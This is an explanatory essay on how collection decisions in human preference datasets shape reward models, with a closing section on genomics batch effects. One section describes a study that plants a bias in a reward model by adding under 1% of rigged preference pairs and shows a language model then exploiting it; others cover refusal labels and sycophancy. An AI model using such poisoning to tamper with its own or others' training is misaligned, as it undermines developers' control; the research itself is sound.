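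The datasets differ in more than who labelled them, so they don't establish that volunteers enjoy jokes and paid workers don't. Refusals are a good example. HH-RLHF's red-teamers were trying to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, which the dataset records as rejected. A visitor to Arena who asks for an erotic story presumably wants to read it, and votes for whichever answer is better. The same person could easily produce labels that favour refusals in HH-RLHF and count against them in Arena.

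The prompts may also explain the contrast over definitive answers. Reddit's users asked for practical advice, where an unqualified answer is often useful, while PRISM's participants had to raise controversial subjects in a third of their conversations. The jokes may also have differed in quality. People wrote the ones on Reddit, while Anthropic models from 2022 or earlier wrote the ones in HH-RLHF, so HH-RLHF's readers may have the same taste in humour as Reddit's but have been shown worse jokes.

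The conflict can be harmful whatever its causes, because developers often train on mixtures of such datasets. Prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF are easy to tell apart, so a reward model trained on both could learn to favour compliance with prompts that resemble Arena's and refusal for prompts that resemble red-teaming.

### How sustainability became a losing feature

The clearest candidate for an artifact of response generation is in Community Alignment. In 13% of its pairs, one response emphasises environmental sustainability and the other doesn't. This emphasis lowers the win rate by 34 points, so a response with it wins about 33% of the time against an equally long one without it.

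Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that the annotators had rejected responses that brought up the environment when the user hadn't asked about it. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a website as a beginner, and the losing response recommended a hosting company that runs on renewable energy. This is a simpler explanation than a dislike of environmentalism, which would be odd given that 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

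The irrelevant advice came from the instruction to represent diverse values. When a question was about websites, the model could follow that instruction only by bringing in a value that had little to do with the subject.

If this explanation is right, other values should also lose, including ones that appeal to quite different people, and they do. Cultural or spiritual reflections lower the win rate by 25 points, an emphasis on community by 20, technological solutions by 19 and economic framing by 14. Answering directly, without turning the question into an ethical or philosophical one, raises it by 36. These features overlap, so the results aren't independent evidence, but it is hard to think of a political outlook that would reject all four of the penalized ones. Real attitudes still play some part, since the dislike of sustainability also varies with annotators' politics. A direct test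 would estimate the slope separately for prompts where sustainability is relevant. If irrelevance explains the penalty, it should mostly disappear on those prompts.

A reward model could do real damage by applying the penalty everywhere, even where the topic is relevant. A win rate of 33% corresponds to a slope of about −0.71. Suppose a user asks for a holiday with a small environmental footprint, and the language model addressed the footprint in half of its replies before optimisation. If the slope carries over to this request, optimisation with a KL coefficient of τ = 0.5 reduces that share to 20%, and τ = 0.1 reduces it to below 0.1%. The same applies to spiritual reflections when a grieving user wants a reply that speaks to their faith. A large reward model might learn to penalise these topics only when they are irrelevant, but it would need training examples where they are relevant.

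HH-RLHF has a similar problem. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points, probably because many of them failed to help. A model can fit those labels by never expressing uncertainty, even when it is justified. Movva and colleagues cite other research finding that training on HH-RLHF makes language models more overconfident.

### What changes between one round of collection and the next

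Companies often collect preference data in rounds because the responses change as the language model improves. Meta collected human annotations for Llama 2 in weekly batches, according to its 2023 report. As the chat model improved, its responses became less like those the reward model had trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons with the latest version before each new round of training. Anthropic did much the same for HH-RLHF. The first responses came from models without reinforcement learning, but by the third tranche they came from models trained with it, which Anthropic updated about once a week.

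Refreshing the data this way is good practice, but it means the collection date and the response models change together. PRISM, from late 2023, shows how quickly comparisons can become dated. Its largest effect in the separate analysis, 44 points, is a preference for an informative answer of several sentences over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, and 23% of its pairs differ in this way. Responses that said only "yes" lost 32 points. Current models rarely answer like that, so the same annotators judging current responses would choose for other reasons. Their slopes for tone or formatting might also appear to grow, because gross failures would decide fewer comparisons.

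Arena's models also changed quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from its comparisons in August 2024 would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023. Arena's developers changed the page for blind comparisons 56 times in those fifteen months, eleven times substantially, although votes didn't jump more at the substantial changes than at arbitrary dates. Companies that pay annotators also revise their guidelines. If a new rule tells annotators to mark down unnecessary refusals, the slope for refusals can change abruptly even if the annotators haven't changed.

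Prompts also differ between collections. Suh and Chang could tell LMSYS conversations from 2023 and Arena conversations from 2025 apart 77.4% of the time, using only the users' messages. Time is only one possible reason. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes chats with a single model and comparisons between models that users had picked themselves, while Arena 140K contains only blind comparisons, some of which continue from an earlier vote. The two WildChat releases better isolate the effect of time, because the second continues the same service into 2025. Suh and Chang could tell those releases apart only 62.8% of the time. But the service had also added newer models, which may have attracted different users and requests.

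### Do the judges change?

The best evidence of drift among judges is the rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena. Part of it comes from newcomers. On their very first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than people who had arrived in May 2023 and saw the same pair of models. Part comes from experience, since voters with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers 2.6 points more often than others in the same month. Neither explains everything. When Chen and colleagues followed the same voters and controlled for how often they had voted, the share still rose by 1.5 points a month. (They identify voters by network address, so some "voters" are several people.)

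Voters' choices between two answers were more stable, though less so in 2023. In the first few months of data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below. The drop is hard to interpret because few people voted in those early months, and on a small set of models. In 2024 the share showed no trend, and the data rule out a change of more than about two points over the period. But the share is an average, so it could have stayed the same even if voters came to like formatting more and jokes less. Because the log contains no text, it can't show whether the effects of such features on votes, which a reward model learns, stayed the same.

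Paid annotators may get better with practice or worse with fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows both in people who each labelled 200 images in one sitting. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed accurate for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

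In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled seven batches of text. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, mostly because of two of the annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The study interprets long runs as a sign of working on autopilot, but a change in the mix of texts may also explain them. Three equally common labels in random order produce runs of 1.5 on average. If one label applies to 60% of the texts and the others to 20% each, the average is 1.8. A late batch with more texts of one kind would therefore have longer runs, and it would tend to have lower chance-corrected agreement as well.

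Like carelessness, this kind of fatigue mainly shrinks every slope. A change in what people value is more serious. In the most relevant experiment, which concerned patients rather than chatbots, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled. People changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

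Much of that is the ordinary inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Sampling error alone would affect neighbouring and distant sessions equally, so this suggests that some people's weights changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics, and others seemed erratic. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, so the people who stayed may not be typical. Tastes in chatbot responses also may not shift as readily as judgements about a moral problem that most people had never considered.

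### Could distress change what annotators prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more specific cause of drift, the sustained strain on data workers who spend long periods with violent or abusive material, under pressure and with little support. They hypothesize that this strain makes workers prefer responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice. Workers could bring the strain with them from content moderation, or develop it while labelling preferences on prompts about abuse or self-harm. Because many annotators share an employer and a schedule, their preferences could shift together, and the drift would then not show up as disagreement between them.

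The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and its effect on preference labels is still unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions:

- The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Affected language models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
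- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotionally charged prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice.
- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively more often than they give a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators, and testing it requires records that companies don't publish. Outsiders can test the others on finished models, but a positive result would be weak evidence of the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their hypothesis with the case of a model that has become equally warm on every topic. But deliberately training a chatbot to comfort people in distress would also make it warmer on their prompts than on neutral ones, even if no annotators were distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design, system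 prompts and later training as alternative explanations.

The hypothesis is easier to weaken than to confirm. It would lose support if labels stayed stable over time once researchers controlled for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes, or if individual annotators showed no drift within a session. Even a clear association between exposure to distressing material and preference could arise because annotators with more exposure receive different tasks. The cleanest test would randomly vary how much distressing material annotators see before they all judge the same preference pairs, although an ethics board would reasonably limit how distressing that material could be.

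## What have trained reward models been shown to pick up?

Public preference datasets contain recognisable batches, whose preferences sometimes conflict. A reward model could therefore learn much about how people collected its training data. Researchers have tested for this in three ways. Some trace a learned preference to a collection decision, such as the choice of response models. Others trace it to an imbalance in the training data without establishing what caused the imbalance. Still others deliberately introduce an imbalance, which shows that it can create a preference but not that a similar imbalance occurs in real datasets.

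### Measuring what a reward model memorised

A reward model can get a preference pair right because it learned a general rule or because that very pair was in its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

CM = E[ P(A ≻ B | x), pair in the training data ] − E[ P(A ≻ B | x), pair held out ]

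Here A is the response the person chose, P is the probability a reward model gives to that choice, and E is the average over many reward models. If models trained on a pair give the person's choice an average probability of 0.90, and models that never saw the pair give it 0.30, then CM is 0.60, and the models get this pair right only because they have seen it. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.93, CM is 0.02 because a general rule already covers the pair. But CM is also 0.02 if the averages are 0.52 and 0.50, and in that case the models have learned almost nothing. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed both averages as well as the difference.

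They drew 25 overlapping training subsets from PRISM (57,900 pairs) and another 25 from the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs), and trained one reward model on each subset. Each pair was in 20 of its dataset's subsets and held out of the other five. They split the data by annotator, so each subset contained either all of a person's pairs or none of them. Otherwise a model could have learned someone's taste from one conversation and applied it to a held-out one.

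The reward models were small, at one billion parameters, but a check on PRISM with three billion parameters and fewer training runs gave strongly correlated results. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, falling to 63% and 69%). A developer who stops after one pass should therefore expect less memorisation.

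The last step was a regression in which a small neural network predicted each pair's CM, and the two averages used to calculate it, from 84 features of the responses and from the datasets' records, such as the response model's name and the annotator's education. The researchers then used SHAP values to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The regression explained 39% of the variance in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

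### The response model's style

On PRISM, the strongest determinant was the model that wrote the response. Its average absolute SHAP value for CM was 0.45, against 0.25 for how strongly the person preferred one response and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models were not given the names of the response models, so they must have relied on differences in the prose, which other classifiers can recognise easily.

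On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to favour responses from models that were popular overall. When a response from an unpopular model won, they predicted the result badly unless they had trained on that pair. They had learned, roughly, to favour responses that sound like a good model's, and had memorised the exceptions. If Flan-T5 had named the right South African president and GPT-4 the wrong one, such a reward model might well have scored GPT-4's answer higher.

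This preference can be traced to the decision to compare 21 models of very different quality in PRISM. Reward models can't use this shortcut in PRISM's later turns, where both responses come from the same model, and they did worse on those pairs. That fits the explanation, although two responses from one model are also likely to be closer in quality.

It is less clear how much of this is an artifact, because people preferred some of these models too. Kendall's tau between the 21 models' average human scores and average reward-model scores was 0.81 to 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on the order of more than 90% of model pairs. GPT-4, for example, was better than Flan-T5. The rule gives wrong scores when a response's style doesn't reflect its quality, such as when a weak new model imitates the prose of a strong one. Leaving one response model out of training and testing on its responses would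 show how serious the problem is, but Verhoeven and colleagues held out only annotators.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the ranking suggests. On its own, the response model's identity explained only 2% of the variance in CM, while the strength of the person's preference explained 21%. The response model's identity explained 27% of the variance in how well the reward models predicted pairs they had trained on, and 12% for held-out pairs. So it is more informative about which pairs are easy than about which ones the reward models memorised.

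The researchers note that these results are associations. Popular models may also write longer answers and refuse less often, and SHAP divides credit among correlated features. A direct test would be to rewrite one model's answers in another's style without changing the content.

Holding out each pair only five times is a smaller problem. If a pair's probability has a standard deviation of 0.15 across training runs, its average over five runs has a standard error of about 0.07. This makes the CM of any single pair unreliable, but the noise should blur a pattern across tens of thousands of pairs rather than create one.

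### The second recruitment wave

In Community Alignment, the annotator's background mattered more than it did in PRISM. The reward models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education less accurately than other people's, especially when the person was not in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but that nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, meant to bring in people with less education. They concluded that the reward models had memorised a trait of this group.

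Wave and education are almost the same variable. About 13% of the annotators were second-wave recruits with at most a secondary education. Only about 2% had the same education but came from the first wave, and about 1% came from the second wave with more education. Among the roughly 770 annotators in the analysis, those two smaller groups contain about 15 and 8 people, far too few to separate the two explanations. Pay is a further complication, because Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on the annotator's country and education.

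The reward models probably did not learn a slope specific to this wave either. Each training subset left out about a fifth of the annotators, so it still contained most of the second wave. A model that had learned the wave's shared tastes should have predicted the held-out members' preferences well, but the predictions for those people were unusually bad.

A compromise slope explains this better. If annotators in the second wave have different preferences but their prompts look like everyone else's, a reward model will learn a slope close to the majority's. It will mispredict the choices of held-out minority annotators and memorise the choices of those it trains on. Noisy labels would produce the same pattern, because a model can memorise random choices but can't predict new ones. Having annotators from both waves label the same pairs twice would help distinguish noise from a difference in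 preferences.

### Long answers, refusals and easy pairs

Some of these reward models' other preferences have no obvious link to a collection decision. On PRISM, the models predicted that longer and more complex responses would win, and relied on length and complexity more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. They also predicted that responses that complied with the request would beat refusals. The memorised pairs often broke these patterns, and in some of them the winning response was a single word.

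The result was the opposite for one kind of sycophancy, accepting the user's framing without question. The reward models did worse on held-out pairs in which only the chosen response did this, so they had apparently not learned to reward it.

Verhoeven and colleagues also criticise the reward models for memorising easy pairs, in which the person strongly preferred one response, when memorising hard ones would be more useful. On PRISM, this result is partly due to the training loss, which included the gap between the person's two ratings. This follows a method from Llama 2 that trains the model to produce a larger score difference when the gap is larger. The loss on Community Alignment had no such term, so the finding there doesn't have this problem, but the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

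They also tried to describe the memorised pairs with the sparse-autoencoder method of Movva's group, but had difficulty reproducing that group's features. They got clearer descriptions only when they also trained the autoencoder to sort pairs by degree of memorisation. Their list for Community Alignment still included bullet points, sustainability and technological solutions again, which is some evidence that these features are not an accident of one analysis.

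### Responses that leave nothing to learn

Zhang and colleagues tested a collection decision more directly when they designed Community Alignment. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and varied only how the responses were produced. One version used responses sampled independently from a single Llama model, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used responses that one model wrote as a set, with instructions to represent diverse values. GPT-4o then labelled every pair according to one of four broad values, such as traditional or secular, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the labelled pairs.

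Models trained on either of the first two versions barely moved towards the chosen value. Their win rates against the original models, as scored by the same judge, stayed close to 50%, while models trained on the jointly written responses won around 70–90% of the time. This is because independently sampled responses rarely differ in the relevant way. On separate everyday prompts, only 15% of independently sampled sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, compared with 60% of jointly written sets.

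This is the cleanest evidence that a collection decision changes what a trained model learns, because the prompts and the judge stayed the same. However, the labels came from a judge that applied one value consistently, which real annotators don't do, and the researchers tested fine-tuned language models, not separate reward models. The successful method's instruction to represent diverse values probably also produced the irrelevant remarks about sustainability that annotators rejected.

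### Preferences that follow an imbalance in the data

Most reward models learn from large mixtures of data whose history is hard to reconstruct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four public reward models trained on one such mixture, the Skywork collection, for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

Ordinary responses differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built counterfactual pairs that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to add the feature, for instance turning a plain sentence about exercise into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, keeps other traces of GPT-4o's editing roughly equal on both sides. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

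The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People liked lists about as much, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about one in eight of the list pairs. They disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and which response was preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

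Part of that gap comes from how it is measured. If people choose the formatted answer 64% of the time, a reward model that predicts this rate correctly will still score the formatted answer higher in every pair where nothing else differs. Counting which response scores higher therefore makes even an accurate reward model look more extreme than the people it learned from. But this effect can't turn a dislike into a preference, so the change of sign is the more important result.

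Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training pairs. A response with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, and a response with jargon beat one without jargon 54.4% of the time. The jargon result resembles the one for the stock phrase in GPT-4's answers. Responses with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, yet people disliked jargon when it was the only difference. Jargon may accompany detail or expertise in ordinary responses, and the jargon added in the rewritten responses may also be heavier than what annotators normally see. The models favored jargon less after further training on pairs in which the response with added jargon lost, which is some evidence that the training data matter.

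Vagueness doesn't fit this account as well. Its correlation with the training labels was close to its correlation with people's judgements of the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did. An imbalance in vagueness itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The models may have learned to reward broad coverage, which vague answers imitate, or inherited the bias from their base models.

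In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared another public reward model, FsfairX, with the 700,000 preference pairs it was trained on. To test a pattern, they took 200 responses that contained it, removed only the pattern, and checked which version the reward model scored higher.

| Pattern | Share of preferred responses with it | Share of rejected responses with it | How often FsfairX scored the version with it higher |
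|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

FsfairX's preferences match the direction of its training data on all six patterns, including the two that were more common in rejected responses. Other models match their training data less closely. Zephyr, for example, which was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization, preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly more common in the rejected responses of its training data.

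The original cause of the imbalance is unknown in both the Skywork collection and the FsfairX data, which each combine several datasets with different labellers, interfaces and response models. A preference for lists may not be an artifact, since most annotators in Community Alignment share it.

### Planting a preference on purpose

*From Lists to Emojis* creates an imbalance to show that it can cause a preference. The paper starts with UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removes every pair in which a response contains the pattern under study. It then adds a small number of pairs in which the responses differ only in the pattern and the one with the pattern always wins, and trains an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

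| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Version with bold text scored higher | Version with a list scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Each row tests bold text and lists in separate reward models. With 200 test pairs, the figures near 50% have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the first increase for bold text, from 57.5% to 61.0%, could be chance. The increases to 88.0% for bold text and 71.5% for lists are much too large to be chance. 0.7% of this dataset is at most about 500 pairs.

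Reward models are harder to corrupt than the small percentage suggests. The researchers had deleted every other pair with the pattern, so the planted pairs were the only evidence about it, and their labels all agreed. In the unfiltered UltraFeedback data, around 30% of responses contain lists, so 500 planted pairs would compete with thousands of ordinary ones. The experiment is a better guide to rare features, such as an unusual phrase that only one vendor's response model uses, because a small batch could supply nearly all the evidence about them.

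The researchers next tested whether a language model would exploit the planted preference. For the main tests, they used a reward model trained on data in which 0.7% of pairs were planted to favor bold text and 1.4% to favor lists. Selecting the response that the reward model scored highest out of 256, instead of taking a single response, raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

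Training had a stronger effect. In each round of iterative training, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained on pairs of the best and worst. The table compares three such rounds with a single round on the same total number of prompts, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last two rows show models from earlier work, which had the same starting point but used reward models trained without planted pairs.

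| Training | Planted pairs? | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One round | Yes | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds | Yes | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | Yes | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Earlier iterative model | No | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Earlier PPO model | No | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Repeated rounds clearly increased formatting more than a single round did. In the last two rows, however, an ordinary reward model trained on a larger mixture of preference data led to more bold text than the one trained with planted pairs. Without a run that differs only in the planted pairs, we can't tell how much of the increase they caused. The comparison suggests that ordinary preference data can produce heavy formatting even when no attacker has tampered with it.

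### Do reward models fail on new prompts?

A reward model that relies on the habits of a particular dataset should do worse elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues cite *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) as recent evidence of this. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused messages from real chatbot users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench, which had no new human prompts.

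The new prompts are only one possible reason. The new test also covers harder subjects, such as following precise instructions. And it asks the reward model to find the one correct response among four, whereas the original compares two. That change alone can lower scores considerably. If a model beats each wrong response 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it beats all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. (The drop is smaller if the errors cluster on the same prompts.)

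Malik and colleagues also checked their prompts for overlap with twenty common language model tests, but not with the reward models' training data. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a reward model does worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Performance was significantly worse when a reward model had learned only from Skywork data and the PPO prompts came from another collection, Tulu 3. It dropped even more when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, so mismatched prompts are not the only factor. Skywork and Tulu also differ in their responses and labels, so the experiment doesn't show which difference between the collections caused the drop. It is still a good reason to test a reward model on the prompts it will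 be used with.

### What nobody has traced from start to finish

For a collection artifact to reach users, a collection decision has to create a regularity in the data, a reward model has to learn it, and the resulting scores have to affect a language model's responses. Each step has supporting evidence, but from different features and models. Verhoeven and colleagues linked the choice of response models in PRISM to reward-model scores, but they didn't train a language model on those scores. The format experiment traced the effect through to a language model's responses, but it started from an artificial imbalance.

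The largest gap concerns pooled data. A reward model trained on a mixture of datasets, such as Arena and HH-RLHF, could in theory treat refusals differently depending on which dataset a prompt resembles. Verhoeven and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, and the studies of mixtures didn't test whether the models' preferences changed with the apparent source of the prompt. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an interface or a collection period on a reward model.

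The diagnostic experiments provide even less direct evidence about deployed chatbots. Their reward models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters and learned from public data, while companies rarely publish the preference data behind their products. A chatbot's tendency to use bullet points could come from its annotators, its response models, its pretraining or a deliberate choice by its developer.

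The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment would be a good subject for a complete test, because the data are public and the likely cause is known. Researchers could train one reward model on the existing pairs and another on new pairs made without the instruction to represent diverse values, then use each to train a copy of the same language model. They could ask both copies to suggest a holiday with a small environmental footprint and count how often the answers mention the footprint.

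## How do genomics researchers detect and remove batch effects?

Genomics, unlike research on preference data, has complete cases in which a laboratory's schedule led to a published conclusion that did not hold up. Genomics researchers have developed several methods to counter batch effects and have measured how some of these methods fail.

### What a gene-expression measurement is

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression. Differences in expression help explain why a tumour behaves differently from the tissue around it. Researchers can measure expression with a microarray, a chip with thousands of spots that each bind RNA from one gene. They label a sample's RNA with a dye, wash it over the chip and scan the brightness of each spot. In RNA sequencing, a newer method, a machine reads fragments of RNA and software counts how many come from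 each gene. Both methods produce thousands of numbers per sample, usually on a log2 scale, where an increase of 1 means twice as much RNA.

The same people, chemicals and machine produce all these numbers. If the June reagent labels RNA more weakly than the March one, thousands of spots dim together, but by different amounts, so scaling each sample to the same overall brightness removes only part of the difference. *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis* (Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek, 2014) lists the technician, the temperature and the day's ozone level as possible causes. Laboratories seldom record all of these, so researchers have to use the processing date as a proxy.

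### A finding that depended on the calendar

In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about 26% of genes differed in expression between people of European and Asian ancestry. Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007). The original count included only genes that passed a very strict threshold, so the reanalysis estimated the share from all the p-values. A gene that doesn't differ between two groups is equally likely to have a p-value anywhere between 0 and 1, so if 11% of p-values are above 0.5, for instance, about 22% of genes don't differ and the other 78% do.

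The estimate for these data was 78%, which seemed implausibly high. The same group had recently estimated 17% for people of European and African ancestry. That study had only eight people per group, but random samples of eight from Spielman's data still gave 43% on average.

The scan dates in the data files provided the explanation. The laboratory had processed nearly all the European samples in 2003–2004 and all the Asian ones in 2005–2006.

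| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Processing years | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, controlling for year | 0% |
| Processing years, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the most damaging because it shows as many differences between years within one population as the first row shows between populations. Ancestry and year coincided almost completely, so controlling for one also removed the effect of the other, and the 0% doesn't mean that the populations are alike.

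Spielman and Cheung conceded in their reply that the samples had not been randomised as their paper described. They stood by their results, citing a separate study and other parts of their own work. The populations may well differ in many genes, but these measurements can't show how many.

### Looking for a batch effect

The easiest check is a table that counts how many samples of each condition are in each batch. It would have exposed the problem in Spielman's data before anyone analysed the genes. The table shows whether researchers could mistake a batch effect for an effect of the condition, but not whether the batch changed the readings.

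Researchers usually detect batch effects with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the weighted sum of genes on which the samples differ most, then a second one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers plot the samples on the first two components and colour the points by batch to see whether samples from the same batch cluster together. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015) did this in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery* for stem cells that a laboratory had turned into different cell types. The first component separated the treatments, and the second varied with the date of the scan.

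A plot of the top components can miss a batch effect that is real but smaller than other differences, as *The importance of batch sensitization in missing value imputation* points out. Guided PCA searches for it directly. Let X be the table of readings, with a row for each sample and a column for each gene, and let Y record which batch each sample belongs to. Ordinary PCA on X finds the direction v₁ with the greatest variance. PCA on YᵀX, which adds up the readings within each batch, finds the direction v_g on which the batches differ most. As *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* explains, the test statistic compares the two:

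δ = Var( X·v_g ) / Var( X·v₁ )

A δ near 1 means that the batches differ along a direction that accounts for almost as much variance as any direction in the data. To judge whether a given δ could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the batch labels many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a δ at least as large.

*A Novel Statistical Method to Diagnose, Quantify and Correct Batch Effects* (Nyamundanda, Poudel and colleagues, 2017) reports a test on 70 breast tumours from three studies. Guided PCA detected a batch effect (p < 0.001), and the paper's own method, which tests principal components one at a time, found it in three of the first five. After correction, the p-value from guided PCA rose to 1. This is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the correction removes the same differences between batch averages that guided PCA tests for.

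Other tests, common in single-cell sequencing, which measures thousands of cells separately, check whether batches mix locally. The best known, kBET, picks a random 10% of cells, finds each one's nearest neighbours (the cells with the most similar gene expression), and uses a chi-squared test to compare the neighbours' batches with those in the whole dataset. If two batches are equally large and a cell has 50 neighbours, a 30 to 20 split gives a chi-squared value of 2 (p = 0.16), which is not significant, while a 40 to 10 split gives 18 (p ≈ 0.00002). The final score is the share of neighbourhoods that fail the test.

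Neighbourhoods can also fail kBET for biological reasons. If one batch has more immune cells than the other, immune cells will mostly have neighbours from that batch even if the laboratory work was flawless. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* therefore runs kBET separately for each cell type, which requires knowing the cell types first.

### Subtracting the batch average

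The simplest correction subtracts each batch's average from its samples, gene by gene. This works when every batch has the same mix of conditions. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain that when the mixes differ, it also removes part of the real difference between conditions.

Suppose a gene reads 8 in healthy tissue and 10 in tumours, and there is no batch effect. The March batch has three healthy samples and one tumour, and the June batch has one healthy sample and three tumours. The batch averages are 8.5 and 9.5. After subtracting each batch's average from its samples, healthy samples average −0.75 and tumours +0.75, so the difference has shrunk from 2 to 1.5.

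Deleting the principal components that differ between batches can also remove biological differences. Nyamundanda and colleagues tried this on two colorectal studies, one with only tumours and the other with tumours and normal tissue. The first two components reflected both the batch and the difference between tumour and normal tissue. Once these were deleted, the only component that still separated the two tissue types explained 9% of the remaining variance, compared with about 30% after two gentler corrections.

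### ComBat

One of those gentler corrections was ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007 and which can estimate the effects of batch and condition together. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write its model as

Y_ijg = α_g + X_ij·β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig·ε_ijg

Y_ijg is the reading of gene g in sample j of batch i. α_g is the gene's overall level, X_ij is the sample's condition, and β_g is how much that condition changes the gene's reading. The batch has an additive effect, γ_ig, which raises or lowers all of its readings of the gene, and a multiplicative effect, δ_ig, which spreads them out or squeezes them together. (This δ is unrelated to the one in guided PCA.) The remaining noise, ε_ijg, has mean zero and variance σ_g².

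ComBat first subtracts the gene's level and the condition's effect from each reading and divides the result by σ_g, so all genes are on the same scale. Averaging these values for each gene within a batch would then give an estimate of γ_ig, but many batches contain only a few samples, so one odd sample can change the average a lot. Boston University's *'Combatting' Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* says earlier methods needed batches of more than 25 samples.

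ComBat makes up for small batches by using the other genes. If most genes rose by about half a unit in June, a gene that seems to have risen by 1.5 units probably rose by less. The estimate therefore moves towards the average for all genes in the batch, which statisticians call shrinkage:

γ* = ( n·τ²·γ̂ + δ²·γ̄ ) / ( n·τ² + δ² )

Here γ̂ is the gene's own estimate, γ̄ is the average over all genes, τ² is the variance of the estimates across genes, and n is the number of samples in the batch. The gene's own estimate gets more weight relative to the average when the batch is large, and less when it is noisy.

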